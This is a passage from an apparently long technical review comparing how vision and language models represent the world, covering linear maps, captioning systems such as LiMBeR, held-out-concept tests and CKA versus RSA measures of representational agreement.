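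Maniparambil, Akshulakov and colleagues (2024) tried the harder task of matching single photographs with their captions in *Do Vision and Language Encoders Represent the World Similarly?*. They used 320 captioned photographs from COCO as known pairs and 500 others as queries. The captions' vectors came from a version of RoBERTa, a text-only language model, that was further trained on pairs of sentences.

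The experiment compared two ways of using the known pairs. One fits a matrix by least squares and looks for the captions nearest to the mapped picture. The other, called local CKA, adds the new picture and a candidate caption to the 320 known pairs and computes CKA over all 321, without fitting anything. It repeats this for every candidate and picks the caption with the highest score, because that caption's similarities to the known captions best fit the picture's similarities to the known pictures.

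The table shows how often the right match was among the first five, which would happen 1% of the time by random guessing. For NoCaps, which contains photographs of objects that COCO lacks, the known pairs still came from COCO. The last column shows results for a different task, in which the method had to rank the right class first out of 100 ImageNet classes.

| Vision encoder | Method | COCO | NoCaps | ImageNet classes |
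|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 (images only) | fitted matrix | 65.4% | 50.3% | 73.5% |
| DINOv2 (images only) | local CKA | 70.5% | 61.8% | 67.7% |
| ConvNeXt (class labels) | fitted matrix | 46.1% | 28.5% | 84.5% |
| ConvNeXt (class labels) | local CKA | 65.5% | 44.4% | 83.3% |
| CLIP's image encoder | fitted matrix | 59.1% | 44.7% | 76.1% |
| CLIP's image encoder | local CKA | 69.9% | 60.5% | 68.7% |
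| CLIP with its own text encoder | no map needed | 96.1% | 99.6% | 86.1% |

DINOv2 was trained without captions or labels, yet a linear map fitted on 320 pairs ranked the right caption in the top five for almost two thirds of the COCO queries and for half of the photographs of unfamiliar objects. The tests were small, with only 500 captions to choose from, and CLIP with its own text encoder made hardly any errors on them.

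ConvNeXt's results depended heavily on the task. It had trained on ImageNet labels, and with a fitted matrix it came within two points of CLIP at naming classes, but it was the worst of the three encoders with captions. Training on class labels teaches a model to separate kinds of object. A caption may also describe the setting or what is happening, which a classifier has less need to represent. Naming classes was also easier because the fit used 320 known pairs for 100 classes, so it had probably included most of the classes in the test. Li and colleagues tested only on classes that their fit had never used.

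Local CKA beat the fitted matrix on captions, but this is weak evidence against linear maps. DINOv2's vectors here have 1,024 numbers, so plain least squares can fit all 320 known pairs exactly, which leaves the rest of the matrix undetermined. A penalty on large entries, as in ridge regression, would probably have helped. Maniparambil and colleagues also chose the known pairs for local CKA to be as varied as possible, but drew those for the matrix at random. In a separate test, using more varied pairs raised local CKA's result from 73.0% to 77.2%, a gain almost as large as its lead over the matrix for DINOv2 on COCO.

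A fitted matrix can also connect an image encoder that was trained jointly with one text encoder to a different text encoder. Maniparambil and colleagues mapped CLIP's image vectors to those of a multilingual sentence encoder and matched pictures with captions in eleven languages. Accuracy ranged from 23.5% to 40.9%, depending on the language. With CLIP's own text encoder, which was trained mainly on English, accuracy was 81.5% in English but only 0.5% in Korean.

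### What more pairs add

*Assessing and Learning Alignment of Unimodal Vision and Language Models* (Zhang, Yang and Agrawal, 2024) used about 7,000 times as many pairs. The researchers trained one linear layer on top of each frozen encoder to map pictures and texts into a shared 2,048-dimensional space. They trained on 2.2 million images from CC3M, a web collection, each with its original caption and a longer one written by a vision-language model.

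Two linear layers are no more flexible than a single matrix when it comes to comparing a picture with a text. If G is the layer for a picture vector x and H the layer for a text vector y, the dot product of the results is

(Gx)·(Hy) = xᵀ(GᵀH)y

so the layers act through the one matrix GᵀH. (Zhang and colleagues also scaled the mapped vectors to length one.) The larger difference from least squares is in the goal of the training. Zhang and colleagues used a contrastive loss, as CLIP does, which raises the similarity of matching pairs and lowers that of mismatched ones. This is closer to what retrieval needs.

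The layers were tested on COCO without further training, and scored by how often the right match was among the first ten, averaged over both directions. With a fixed text encoder, most vision models scored between 50% and 75%, and DINOv2 did best. Its large version, paired with the strong text-only encoder NV-Embed-v2, reached 78.1% using two linear layers trained on 2.2 million pairs. On this measure, that nearly matched a large CLIP model trained jointly on 400 million pairs, which reached 80.1%.

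MAE scored far below the other vision models, even though Li and colleagues had found that its concept vectors, each averaged over many pictures, did only slightly worse than ResNet's. Zhang and colleagues found that a vision model's alignment correlated more strongly with how well an image's nearest neighbours predict its class (0.991) than with how well a linear classifier can separate the classes (0.847), where MAE was the outlier. MAE's vectors contain information about what is in a picture, but pictures of the same kind of thing do not form tight groups. Averaging over many pictures removes that scatter, which may explain why MAE did better in Li and colleagues' test.

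Zhang and colleagues then built a stronger system, SAIL, whose trained layers are not linear. These layers use a gated linear unit, which computes two linear functions of the input, sets the negative values of one to zero, and multiplies the results together. The researchers compared this unit with other layers on CC3M, using DINOv2 and a smaller text encoder. The figures show how often the right match in COCO ranked first.

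| Trained layer and loss | Picture to text | Text to picture |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, CLIP's loss | 13.5% | 11.1% |
| Ordinary non-linear layer, CLIP's loss | 10.7% | 8.0% |
| Gated linear unit, CLIP's loss | 22.5% | 16.1% |
| Gated linear unit, new loss | 36.0% | 25.4% |

The gated layer clearly beat the linear one, but the ordinary non-linear layer did worse. Changing the loss improved performance more than changing the layer did. Zhang and colleagues did not test a linear layer with the new loss in this comparison, so it is unclear how much of SAIL's final performance depends on the layer being non-linear.

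The full SAIL system was trained on 23 million picture-caption pairs, about 6% of the 400 million used to train a large CLIP model. With DINOv2 and NV-Embed-v2, SAIL ranked the right COCO caption first for 62.4% of pictures and the right picture first for 48.6% of captions, while CLIP scored 59.7% and 43.0%. SAIL was also slightly better at naming ImageNet classes, with 73.4% against 72.7%. But it recognised only 44.6% of car models, where CLIP recognised 89.6%. DINOv2 may not separate similar cars well enough, or the 23 million captions may rarely name the car model.

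These systems show that frozen, separately trained encoders can support good retrieval. They provide weaker evidence about how similar the encoders were to begin with, because the added layers can learn a good deal from millions of pairs. Li and colleagues used only a few hundred pairs, so their results are better evidence of the encoders' initial similarity. A match made without any pairs would be better evidence still.

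### Matching without pairs

The linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in 2020 that a model trained on text alone could not connect words to the world. In one version of their thought experiment, the model also has a large collection of photographs, but none is linked to any text. Li and colleagues reply that this argument fails if the representations of images and text are similar enough to align with little or no supervision.

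Li and colleagues tried three algorithms designed to align the vocabularies of two languages without a dictionary. All three produced useless solutions. When started from the correct map with noise added, the algorithms recovered the map as long as the noise was not too great. Li and colleagues take this as a sign that enough random starting points would eventually lead to the correct map, but they did not show this.

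Schnaus, Araslanov and Cremers (2025) succeeded on small sets of classes in *It's a (Blind) Match! Towards Vision-Language Correspondence without Parallel Data*. They did not fit a matrix. They computed the distances between all classes in the vision model, did the same in the language model, and searched for the pairing that makes the two tables agree best. If Xᵢⱼ is the distance between picture classes i and j, Y holds the distances between words, and π assigns a word to each picture class, the task is

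minimise over π: Σᵢⱼ (Xᵢⱼ − Yπ(i)π(j))²

For ten classes there are 3,628,800 possible pairings, few enough to check every one. For 40 classes there are about 8 × 10⁴⁷, so Schnaus and colleagues developed a faster search method.

One test used ten everyday classes, such as cats, dogs and airplanes, in two collections of photographs, CIFAR-10 and CINIC-10. Pairing DINOv2 with suitable text-only language models matched up to 80% of the classes correctly on CIFAR-10 and 100% on CINIC-10, compared with 10% for random pairing. Accuracy can vary widely between random samples of the pictures. With one language model, it averaged 69.5% on CIFAR-10, with a standard deviation of 24 points.

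The search method mattered as much as the models. In one ten-class problem, the best possible pairing was completely correct, but three faster methods, which often stopped at a worse pairing, got only 18.5% to 38.0% of the classes right. This may partly explain why Li and colleagues' attempts failed, because even when the correct pairing is the best one, it can be hard to find, especially among thousands of words.

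Matching larger sets worked only for selected classes. From two collections of 100 classes, Schnaus and colleagues picked the subsets on which the vision and language distances agreed most, and matching was accurate mainly for subsets of fewer than 40. Picking those subsets required the correct pairing, so the result shows that they exist but doesn't provide a way to find them without pairs. CLIP's image encoder was the most accurate at most subset sizes. On one of the collections, DINOv2's accuracy fell more steeply than that of CLIP or a label-trained classifier as the subsets grew. Schnaus and colleagues suggest that DINOv2 represents broad concepts consistently but finer ones less reliably.

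Some obstacles would remain even with better models. If two groups of classes have the same internal distances, swapping them changes nothing in the tables, just as the false map between animals and vehicles preserved every distance in the earlier example. The new method's computing time also grows with the fifth power of the number of classes, and at 100 classes the method could no longer confirm that it had found the best pairing.

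A little of the agreement may also come from simple properties of photographs. Schnaus and colleagues found that even untrained networks and raw pixel values agree with the language model better when the pairs are correct than when they are shuffled, though much less than trained models do. Pictures of farm animals, for example, often have green backgrounds, so they are similar in colour as well as subject.

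These tests used no picture-word pairs for the matching, but someone had already sorted the photographs into classes. In a last experiment on CIFAR-10, Schnaus and colleagues instead used a standard clustering algorithm to divide the unlabelled photographs into ten groups, then matched the group averages to the ten class names. With DINOv2, 51.1% of the photographs received the correct name. The method still required knowing the number of classes and their names.

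## What can a language model say about an image that reaches it through one linear layer?

In a retrieval test, a map succeeds if it puts a picture closer to the right caption than to the others on a given list. Merullo and colleagues set a more open task, using a linear map to feed pictures into a frozen language model and having the model write the captions. They call the system LiMBeR, short for "linearly mapping between representation spaces".

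### How LiMBeR works

The language model in LiMBeR is GPT-J, a text-only model with six billion parameters. GPT-J first turns each input token into a vector of 4,096 numbers. All later computation works on these vectors, so they don't have to come from words. LiMBeR takes the vectors that a frozen image encoder produces for a picture, multiplies each by a trained matrix, and puts the results in front of the text, where word vectors would normally be. GPT-J then generates a caption one token at a time.

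Training changes only P. For a photograph whose caption has the tokens y₁, …, yₘ, it lowers

−Σₜ log p(yₜ | Pv₁, …, Pvₖ, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

which is small when GPT-J gives each token of the real caption a high probability.

Unlike least squares, LiMBeR's training has no target vector for each picture, and any output of P will do if GPT-J then produces the right words. Training can therefore adapt the matrix to whatever GPT-J's many non-linear layers do with their input, so a good caption is evidence about the matrix and the language model together. LiMBeR also used far more pairs than Li and colleagues' dictionary. It trained for 15,000 steps of 2,048 examples from CC3M, about ten passes through three million captioned images.

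Merullo and colleagues trained a separate matrix for each of several image encoders. The main three were BEiT, trained on images alone; an ImageNet classifier, trained with class labels; and CLIP's image encoder, trained jointly with a text encoder using full captions. The encoders also differ in size and in how many vectors they pass to GPT-J for each picture (196 for BEiT, 144 for CLIP and two for the classifier). The researchers lacked the computing power to control for these differences.

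### Captions improve with linguistic supervision

The table shows results for captioning COCO photographs and answering questions about pictures. CIDEr-D measures how closely a caption's wording matches captions that people wrote, with more weight on informative words. CLIPScore uses CLIP to measure how well the caption fits the picture, so "pool" in place of "lake" still gets some credit. GPT-J received four solved examples before each question.

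| Image encoder | Captions, CIDEr-D | Captions, CLIPScore | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 54.9 | 76.2 | 40.3% |
| ImageNet classifier | 36.2 | 68.9 | 39.2% |
| BEiT | 22.3 | 63.6 | 31.7% |
| BEiT after training on class labels | 51.0 | 74.2 | not reported |
| Classifier network with random weights | 4.8 | 49.5 | 37.4% |
| No image | – | – | 37.0% |

Captions generated from BEiT's features score far above those from a random network, so a linear layer can carry useful content from an encoder trained without captions or labels. However, BEiT's captions are vaguer than those from the other trained encoders and more often name a related but wrong object.

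The comparison between the two versions of BEiT is the best evidence that labels help. Both have the same architecture and learned from the same collection of photographs, but only one was also trained on the class labels. That version had a CIDEr-D score of 51.0, close to CLIP's, compared with 22.3 for the other. On NoCaps, it scored 45.3 and CLIP scored 43.9. The gap between CLIP and the ImageNet classifier is therefore weak evidence on whether an encoder learns more from captions than from labels. The classifier had learned only 1,000 classes, while BEiT's labels came from the larger version of ImageNet.

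Freezing both models did little to hurt performance. Merullo and colleagues compared LiMBeR with MAGMA, an earlier system that also trains the image encoder and small layers inside the language model. With the same CLIP encoder and GPT-J, their own copy of MAGMA scored 47.5 on COCO and the released version scored 52.1, both lower than LiMBeR with its single matrix. Training the ImageNet classifier along with its matrix only changed the score from 36.2 to 35.3.

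Newer models show a similar gap between encoders trained with and without language. In *LatentLens*, Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026) connected three image encoders to three frozen language models of seven to eight billion parameters. An automated judge gave the captions an average of 6.8 out of 10 with CLIP and the related SigLIP, but only 4.4 with DINOv2. The trained connector was a three-layer non-linear network, so the limits of a linear map can't explain DINOv2's weaker captions.

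### Questions about the picture

Given four examples, GPT-J answered 37.0% of the questions correctly without any image, because many questions have a likely answer. Adding BEiT's vectors lowered this to 31.7%. Merullo and colleagues take this as a sign that BEiT's vectors lack the details needed to answer the questions. Their results by question type suggest a second cause.

| Question begins | No image | BEiT | ImageNet classifier | CLIP |
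|---|---|---|---|---|
| "How many" | 33.6% | 18.8% | 34.8% | 23.3% |
| "Is the" | 64.1% | 58.9% | 64.6% | 61.1% |
| "What sport is" | 22.0% | 36.6% | 36.7% | 67.6% |
| "What animal is" | 10.2% | 16.8% | 28.6% | 63.6% |
| "What room is" | 15.0% | 24.0% | 39.3% | 65.9% |

BEiT's vectors helped with questions about sports, animals and rooms, and on sports they did as well as the classifier's. They hurt most on counting, the most common type of question, where CLIP's vectors also did worse than no image. BEiT and CLIP are the two encoders that pass many vectors to GPT-J. Four examples and a question involve five pictures, which take 980 vectors with BEiT but only ten with the classifier. A long run of unfamiliar input may make GPT-J worse at using the examples or giving the most likely answer. If so, BEiT's low overall score of 31.7% partly reflects the test format and understates how much image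 information the linear map passes to GPT-J.

Without solved examples, BEiT's vectors raised accuracy from 20.6% to 24.9%, but vectors from a random network raised it to 25.3%. Some of the improvement must therefore come from having anything in place of the picture.

### Which animal is it?

To see what kind of mistakes the system makes, Merullo and colleagues used 37,000 photographs of 50 kinds of animal. A caption counted as correct if it named the animal in the picture. For incorrect captions, they measured how close the named animal was to the right one in WordNet with the Wu-Palmer similarity:

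similarity = 2 × depth of the nearest shared category / (depth of one word + depth of the other)

Depth is the number of levels below the top of the hierarchy, so two words score high if they separate only near the bottom. Each kind of animal also has a list showing which of 85 properties apply to it, such as stripes, claws or living in the jungle. The last column of the table shows how well the properties of the named animals match those of the animal in the image, where 1 is a perfect match.

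| Source of the name | Right animal | Similarity of wrong names | Match of properties |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 59% | 0.79 | 0.98 |
| ImageNet classifier | 43% | 0.81 | 0.96 |
| BEiT | 13% | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| Network with random weights | 0.4% | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| An animal picked at random | – | 0.76 | 0.71 |

Merullo and colleagues conclude that BEiT's vectors transfer broad perceptual information even when the name is wrong, since BEiT's mistakes are as close to the right animal as those of the other encoders. But the similarity score is weak evidence for this. An animal picked at random from the list scores 0.76, because most of the 50 animals are mammals and any two mammals share many levels of the hierarchy.

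The properties separate BEiT more clearly from a random choice, with a score of 0.89 against 0.71. The 0.89 includes captions that name the right animal, which raises it, and the score varies a lot between animals. For rhinoceroses, which BEiT's captions named only 4% of the time, the properties scored 0.81, compared with 0.48 for a random animal. For German shepherds, they scored lower than a random animal's would (0.76 against 0.88).

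A test on the most common nouns in COCO captions supports the claim better. These nouns include people, vehicles and household objects as well as animals, so a random baseline scores only about 0.4. BEiT's captions contained the exact noun less often than the other encoders' captions did, but for four of the five groups of nouns, the closest word in BEiT's captions was about as similar to the correct noun as the closest word in the others', or more similar. For example, a picture of a bus often led to the name of another vehicle.

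The animal test also underestimates how often the captions were right. The researchers looked for animal names by splitting each caption at the spaces and checking single words. Six two-word names, including "polar bear" and "Siamese cat", scored zero with every encoder, probably because no single word could match them. Without those six, the averages rise to about 67% for CLIP, 49% for the classifier and 15% for BEiT. The same problem may explain why CLIP's supposed mistakes on polar bears had a similarity of 0.96, since the test would score a correct caption as close but wrong.

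BEiT averaged 13%, but its results varied widely between animals. Its captions named horses 85% of the time, zebras 77% and tigers 75%, but never giant pandas or raccoons, which the classifier's captions named in about three quarters of cases. When Merullo and colleagues plotted the encoders' vectors for these photographs, those from the classifier and CLIP formed tight groups for each kind of animal. BEiT's most distinct group was animals that live in water, which is consistent with its training without labels.

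### Is the category missing, or can the language model not use it?

BEiT's captions could miss an animal's name because BEiT's vectors don't distinguish that animal from others, or because GPT-J can't use the distinction after the linear layer. Merullo and colleagues used probes to test which explanation was right. A probe is a small classifier, here a single linear layer, trained to predict a category directly from the encoder's vectors. If the probe succeeds, the vectors contain the category in a form that a linear function can extract.

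Probes trained on COCO's 80 object types did worse with BEiT than with the other two trained encoders, but much better than with a random network. BEiT's vectors therefore encode the categories, though more weakly. BEiT trailed the other two by about as much on broad groups, such as vehicles, as on single object types. If it represented broad groups well and only single types poorly, the gap should have been smaller for the groups.

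On CIFAR-100, a collection of tiny pictures in 100 classes, BEiT scored higher than the ImageNet classifier, 0.57 against 0.47, on a measure that accounts for both missed and false labels. Merullo and colleagues attribute this to the pictures' low resolution, which is unlike anything in the classifier's training. Still, the result shows that a probe trained on labels can use BEiT's vectors to separate many categories.

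The researchers then trained probes on CC3M and tested them on COCO, to match LiMBeR's conditions. In general, the objects that a probe could recognise were the same ones that appeared in the captions. This suggests that the encoder limits what information reaches the language model, and that the linear layer passes on most of what a linear function can find. The comparison is least informative for BEiT, because its probes lost much of their accuracy between CC3M and COCO, and the captions often did better than the probes.

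The matrix P does not have to lose any information, because BEiT's vectors have 1,024 numbers and GPT-J's input vectors have 4,096, so P can send every distinct BEiT vector to a distinct input. The hard part is arranging those inputs so that GPT-J responds with the right word. P has to do this for every kind of content at once, whereas a probe only has to separate 80 labels. P could easily convey a category poorly if that category accounts for little of the variation in BEiT's vectors. MAE, the other encoder trained on masked images, showed a similar pattern in Zhang and colleagues' tests, where a classifier could identify categories that did not form tight groups.

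### The language model does part of the translation

Later work on similar systems suggests that the linear layer does not turn each part of a picture into a word. In *How Visual Representations Map to Language Feature Space in Multimodal LLMs*, Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025) repeated the LiMBeR design with CLIP's image encoder and a frozen two-billion-parameter Gemma 2. They then examined the image vectors at each of Gemma's 26 layers with sparse autoencoders, which break a model's inner vectors into a small number of features from a large dictionary. Earlier researchers had built these dictionaries from Gemma's processing of text. The image vectors fitted the dictionaries poorly in the early layers, and they did not activate features whose descriptions matched the picture until around layer 18.

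Krojer and colleagues found recognisable content in much earlier layers. They compared image vectors with the vectors that the language model produces for words in sentences, and allowed matches between different layers. Image vectors at the input and in the early layers were most similar to text vectors from the middle layers, roughly 8 to 16. This is compatible with the finding of Venhoff and colleagues, who compared each layer only with features from the same layer. An early image vector that resembles a word vector from the middle layers would match early-layer features poorly. Krojer and colleagues mostly used a non-linear connector, but linear ones also gave recognisable image vectors.

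Schwettmann and colleagues (2023) had reached a similar conclusion with an image encoder trained without labels. According to *Identifying Multi-modal Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers via Two-stage Filtering* (2025), they found that units deep inside a frozen text model convert the visual input into words and causally affect the captions.

LiMBeR is therefore weaker evidence for a linear relation between two sets of vectors than a direct fit would be, because a deep non-linear network finishes the work. This may also explain why Merullo and colleagues found very low correlations between the image encoders' similarities and GPT-J's on pictures and captions of ten animals, even though the captioning worked. (They used the vector of each caption's last token, a choice with which Huh and colleagues also found little agreement.)

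### Removing a concept from the paired data

LiMBeR's training captions name most common objects, including many of the animals in the test. The matrix could therefore have learned separately to match one kind of picture with "horse" and another with "zebra". In 2026, Gideoni and colleagues tested whether a connected system can name something that both of its parts already represent but that never appeared in its paired training data.

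The researchers chose concepts such as zebra, banana, pizza, umbrella and toothbrush. The vision models were ImageNet classifiers whose classes include all of these, and the language models had learned the words from text. The researchers then removed every image-text pair whose text named the concept or whose image CLIP scored as likely to show it. They trained the adapter, the layer or small network that connects the two models, on the remaining pairs and tested the system on about 100 images per concept.

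The captioning system had one linear layer between a vision transformer and the smallest version of GPT-2, both frozen. The retrieval system put a linear layer on each model and had to match a picture with one of 1,000 prompts, one for each ImageNet class. Both systems were trained on COCO. The third system was a version of LLaVA-1.5-7B, a much larger model that answers questions about images. The figures in brackets are 95% confidence intervals. They are wide because the small systems used only five concepts and the large one used 15.

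| System | Concept removed | All pairs included |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | 3.8% (0.2–9.2) | 81.0% (47.3–99.4) |
| Captioning | 1.2% (0.0–3.0) | 84.0% (57.9–98.6) |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 21.5% (11.9–32.8) | 87.3% (80.0–94.1) |

Gideoni and colleagues explain the failure by comparing the adapter to a lookup table. If vision and language shared enough structure, a map fitted on other concepts would still send a zebra picture to the right place, just as a map between English and Spanish can translate words it was not fitted on. If they shared none, the adapter could still learn a separate entry for each concept in its training data, but it would have no entry for anything else. Good captions of familiar objects are possible in both cases, so telling them apart requires testing the adapter on concepts removed from its training data.

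But the full-data results are too high a standard for this test. Even Mikolov and colleagues' map from English to Spanish ranked the correct translation of a new word first only about half the time at best. A detection rate of 3.8% is still far below that, but poor agreement between vision and language accounts for only part of the drop from 81%.

### Is the adapter a lookup table?

The linear form of the adapter does not explain the failure. Gideoni and colleagues repeated the captioning experiment with a small non-linear network and with an attention block, which can combine information from different parts of the picture. Detection of the removed concepts was 1.2% with the linear layer, 2.0% with the non-linear network and 2.2% with attention. Detection by the retrieval systems ranged from 1.6% to 8.9% across adapters and ways of combining the vectors, and the highest score came from a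 linear adapter. All versions reached about 80% or more when training included the concepts.

The LLaVA-1.5 result does not test a linear map. LLaVA-1.5 normally connects its vision and language models with a small non-linear network, and Gideoni and colleagues count their LLaVA runs as non-linear. They also replaced its usual CLIP encoder with an ImageNet classifier and trained small additions to the language model's weights, so the language model was not fully frozen.

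Another possible explanation is that training on captions without the word "zebra" makes a system unlikely to produce that word, even if the adapter maps the picture correctly. Gideoni and colleagues asked the language model from their trained LLaVA system text-only questions, such as what a zebra is, and it still recognised the concepts. In the small captioning system, GPT-2 was frozen, so training could not have removed any concepts from it. But the adapter's output could still steer the language model toward the vocabulary of the captions the adapter was trained on.

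The retrieval system is better evidence here because it generates no words, so suppression of words can't explain its failure. The prompt for "zebra" was always among its options, but it still matched only 3.8% of pictures correctly. That is well above the 0.1% expected from guessing, so the map carried some information about the missing concepts.

Suppression may still have contributed to the captioning result. The captioning systems detected up to 7.2% of the removed concepts during training, but only about 1% to 2% at the end. Picking the best of many measurements exaggerates the peak, but if the decline is real, further training made the systems worse at naming what they had not seen. The retrieval systems also declined, from a peak of 10.3%, so overfitting to the training concepts could explain the decline equally well. Measuring how probable the missing word was when a caption omitted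 it would test for suppression directly, but Gideoni and colleagues did not do this.

LLaVA detected 21.5% of the removed concepts, which might suggest that larger systems partly overcome the problem. Lucky guesses explain little of this result, although LLaVA's longer answers do give it more chances to guess, since a description of a bathroom may mention a toothbrush whether or not the picture shows one. Merullo and colleagues had raised the same concern about LiMBeR, whose captions may mention a sandcastle just because they have mentioned a beach. But when Gideoni and colleagues asked LLaVA to name only the main object, in at most eight tokens, it still detected 19.6% of the concepts.

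Leaks in the training data may explain more of it. The researchers at first removed "toothbrush" but missed "tooth brush", and the roughly 20 remaining pairs made LLaVA detect toothbrushes much more often. When they removed pictures with a stricter filter, accuracy fell by about half. This filter may have caught more hidden examples of the concepts, but it may also have removed pictures of similar things that help a map place a new concept.

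LLaVA's mistakes are more informative than its accuracy. It described an umbrella as a colourful kite, a pizza as a round pie with a crust, and a zebra as a "black and white striped giraffe". We would not expect a strict lookup table to combine stripes with a giraffe. LLaVA had apparently learned to describe stripes and animals from other pictures and could combine the two in a new case, though it had not linked the image to the word "zebra".

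### Why unseen classes still land in the right neighbourhood

Li and colleagues' maps put the right word for an unseen class among the 100 nearest words about 64% of the time. This is far better than the near-total failure to detect zebras, mostly because the standard is looser. A picture that lands beside "giraffe" when the right word is "zebra" probably counts as a success by Li and colleagues' measure, but it counts as a failure in the zebra experiment. Li and colleagues' exact hit rate is about 5%, close to the 3.8% in Gideoni and colleagues' retrieval test.

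Some algebra shows why a fitted matrix would get the neighbourhood right and the name wrong. Suppose that the fit used concepts with vision vectors x₁, …, xₙ, and write the vector of a new concept as a mixture of these plus a remainder r that is perpendicular to all of them:

x = a₁x₁ + … + aₙxₙ + r

A linear map W sends this to

Wx = a₁Wx₁ + … + aₙWxₙ + Wr

The fitted pairs determine every term except the last, Wr, which ridge regression sets to zero. If a zebra's vector were 0.6 times a horse's plus 0.4 times a tiger's plus a remainder r, the map would send it to the same mixture of the language vectors for "horse" and "tiger". That point may well be close to "zebra", since language models also place similar animals together. But r contains whatever distinguishes a zebra from every mixture of the fitted animals, and the map discards it. With noisy pictures, r will rarely be exactly perpendicular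 to the training data, but the same problem arises for any direction in which the training pictures hardly vary.

Unlike a lookup table, a matrix that works this way can blend its entries and place new things between old ones. It relies on the fact that things close together in the vision model are often close together in the language model. This is enough to narrow an image down to a region of 100 words, but seldom to identify the exact name.

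The number of concepts in the fit should matter for the same reason. The more concepts it includes, the less of a new concept is left over in r. Li and colleagues fitted their largest dictionary on more than 4,000 classes, while COCO's photographs centre on 80 types of object. A wider range of concepts might also explain some of LLaVA's higher score, since its training pairs cover more subjects than COCO, but LLaVA's size and possible leaks are equally plausible causes.

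Li and colleagues also had the advantage of averaging over many pictures, while Gideoni and colleagues tested single ones. Some success on new objects is possible without averaging. Maniparambil and colleagues' matrix for DINOv2 ranked the right caption in the top five for half of the single photographs of unfamiliar objects. But a place in the top five of 500 captions again shows only that the map reached the right region, and a caption can match on the setting or the action even if the map misplaces the object.

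The choice of vision model may also have made the zebra test harder. Gideoni and colleagues needed encoders that clearly recognised the missing concepts, so they used classifiers trained on those classes. Such training pushes each class away from the others, which could leave more of a zebra's vector in r. Li and colleagues, by contrast, tested classes that their classifiers had not been trained on. An encoder trained without labels, such as DINOv2, might place zebras closer to a mixture of other animals, but the experiment with removed concepts did not include one.

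## Does agreement go beyond broad categories?

A linear map fitted on other concepts usually maps an image to the right region of the language model's space but seldom to the right word. Agreement about nearest neighbours also nearly vanished when the gallery grew to millions of items. Both results suggest that vision and language models share broad categories and little else, but neither result measures coarse and fine structure separately. Koepke and colleagues measured them separately on ImageNet, using its class labels to compare the models first between classes and then within each class.

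### Photographs with captions of seven lengths

ImageNet's validation set contains photographs of 1,000 classes but no captions. Koepke and colleagues therefore had Gemini 3 Flash, a Google model that takes both images and text, describe each photograph at seven lengths, from one sentence of under 15 words to at least 1,000 words. They instructed Gemini to describe objects, colours, textures, spatial relationships, background and lighting, and not to invent anything.

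The researchers compared DINOv2 with 12 separately trained language models, choosing the best layers for each pair and correcting the scores for chance. They also measured how well models of the same kind agree. Two vision models from one family reached an RSA of about 0.95, while DINOv2 and DINOv3 reached about 0.82. Six language models from different families, given the same captions, agreed at 0.94 to 0.98 on the order of items within a class. Models of the same kind therefore arrange even very similar items consistently.

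The table shows how close vision and language models came to the vision models' agreement with each other.

| Comparison | Share of the vision ceiling |
|---|---|
| CKA, all photographs | 83–92% |
| RSA, all photographs | 51–58% |
| RSA, class averages | 84% (0.79 against 0.94) |
| RSA, photographs within one class | 77–85% |

These shares depend on which vision models set the ceiling. In a closely related test, DINOv2 and the language model OpenLlama had an RSA of 0.55. That is 58% of the ceiling set by two models of one family, but 67% of the ceiling set by DINOv2 and DINOv3. The 84% for class averages is the most favourable figure, because its ceiling comes from the vision pair that agreed least.

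### Why CKA gives a higher share than RSA

Another way of writing CKA shows how strongly it favours the largest directions. Let λᵢ be the variance of the vision model's vectors along their i-th main direction, and μⱼ the same for the language model's j-th. If cᵢⱼ is the correlation between the items' positions along those two directions, then

CKA = Σ λᵢμⱼcᵢⱼ² / √(Σ λᵢ² × Σ μⱼ²)

In CKA, a direction with a tenth as much variance as another in both models counts only a hundredth as much. For DINOv2 and OpenLlama, the three largest directions hold 27% and 31% of the variance, respectively, but account for 80% of CKA's weight.

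RSA, by contrast, counts every pair of photographs equally. Most pairs show unrelated things and are about equally far apart, so small directions often determine which of two pairs ranks closer. If two models share the large contrasts but differ in the small ones, CKA will be high and RSA much lower. The table shows this pattern, but it could also appear if the small directions were just noise.

### Removing all but the largest directions

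To rule out noise, Koepke and colleagues reduced both models' vectors to their few largest directions and then added the others back. They used 5,000 photographs, spread evenly across the classes, with 500-word captions. The RSA between DINOv2 and OpenLlama peaked at 0.75 with three directions and fell to 0.55 with all of them.

The RSA between two vision models fell by only 0.02, and between two language models by 0.003, whereas noise would have reduced the agreement between models of the same kind too. The researchers also compared each shortened set of vectors with the same model's full set. With three directions, the correlation was about 0.7 in both models, and it kept rising as they added more. So the small directions help determine how each model arranges the photographs, and their effect is similar in models of the same kind.

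The result was similar for all 12 language models. Half of the 24 tests used single photographs and half used class averages. RSA peaked at three directions in 23 of the 24. Beyond the peak, it fell by 0.10 to 0.25 for single photographs but by only 0.05 to 0.08 for class averages. Averaging a class removes the differences between its photographs, so most of the disagreement must come from those differences.

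The directions after the third must contain some shared structure, even though adding them lowers RSA, because the nearest-neighbour agreement that Herbst and colleagues measured needed about 100 directions. Koepke and colleagues' conclusion that the small directions hold structure with no match in the other kind of model is therefore too strong.

### Why agreement within classes looks better than agreement overall

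Koepke and colleagues report that the models reach 77–85% of the vision ceiling for the order of photographs within a class, but only 51–58% for the order of all photographs. These figures seem to contradict their claim that the gap is largest where the structure is finest, since the order within a class is the finer of the two.

The overall score barely measures order within classes. It used 15 photographs from each of the 1,000 classes, so only about one pair in a thousand comes from the same class. The low score must therefore come from pairs in different classes, yet the models agree fairly well on the distances between class averages.

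Some algebra shows how both can be true. Write the vector of a photograph as the average of its class, m, plus its own deviation from that average, e. The squared distance between a photograph in class A and one in class B is then

‖m_A − m_B‖² + ‖e_A − e_B‖² + 2(m_A − m_B)·(e_A − e_B)

The test on class averages uses only the first term. Within a class, m_A and m_B are equal, so only the second term remains. The overall ranking depends on all three terms, so it also depends on how large the differences between classes are compared with those between individual photographs.

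Suppose one photograph shows a dog on a beach, another a seal on a beach, and a third a wolf in snow. A model that gives more weight to the setting will place the dog nearer to the seal, while one that gives more weight to the kind of animal will place it nearer to the wolf. Two such models could agree perfectly on the class averages and on the order within every class and still rank these pairs differently. This kind of disagreement probably explains much of the low overall score, and it is consistent with the smaller drop for class averages in the truncation test.

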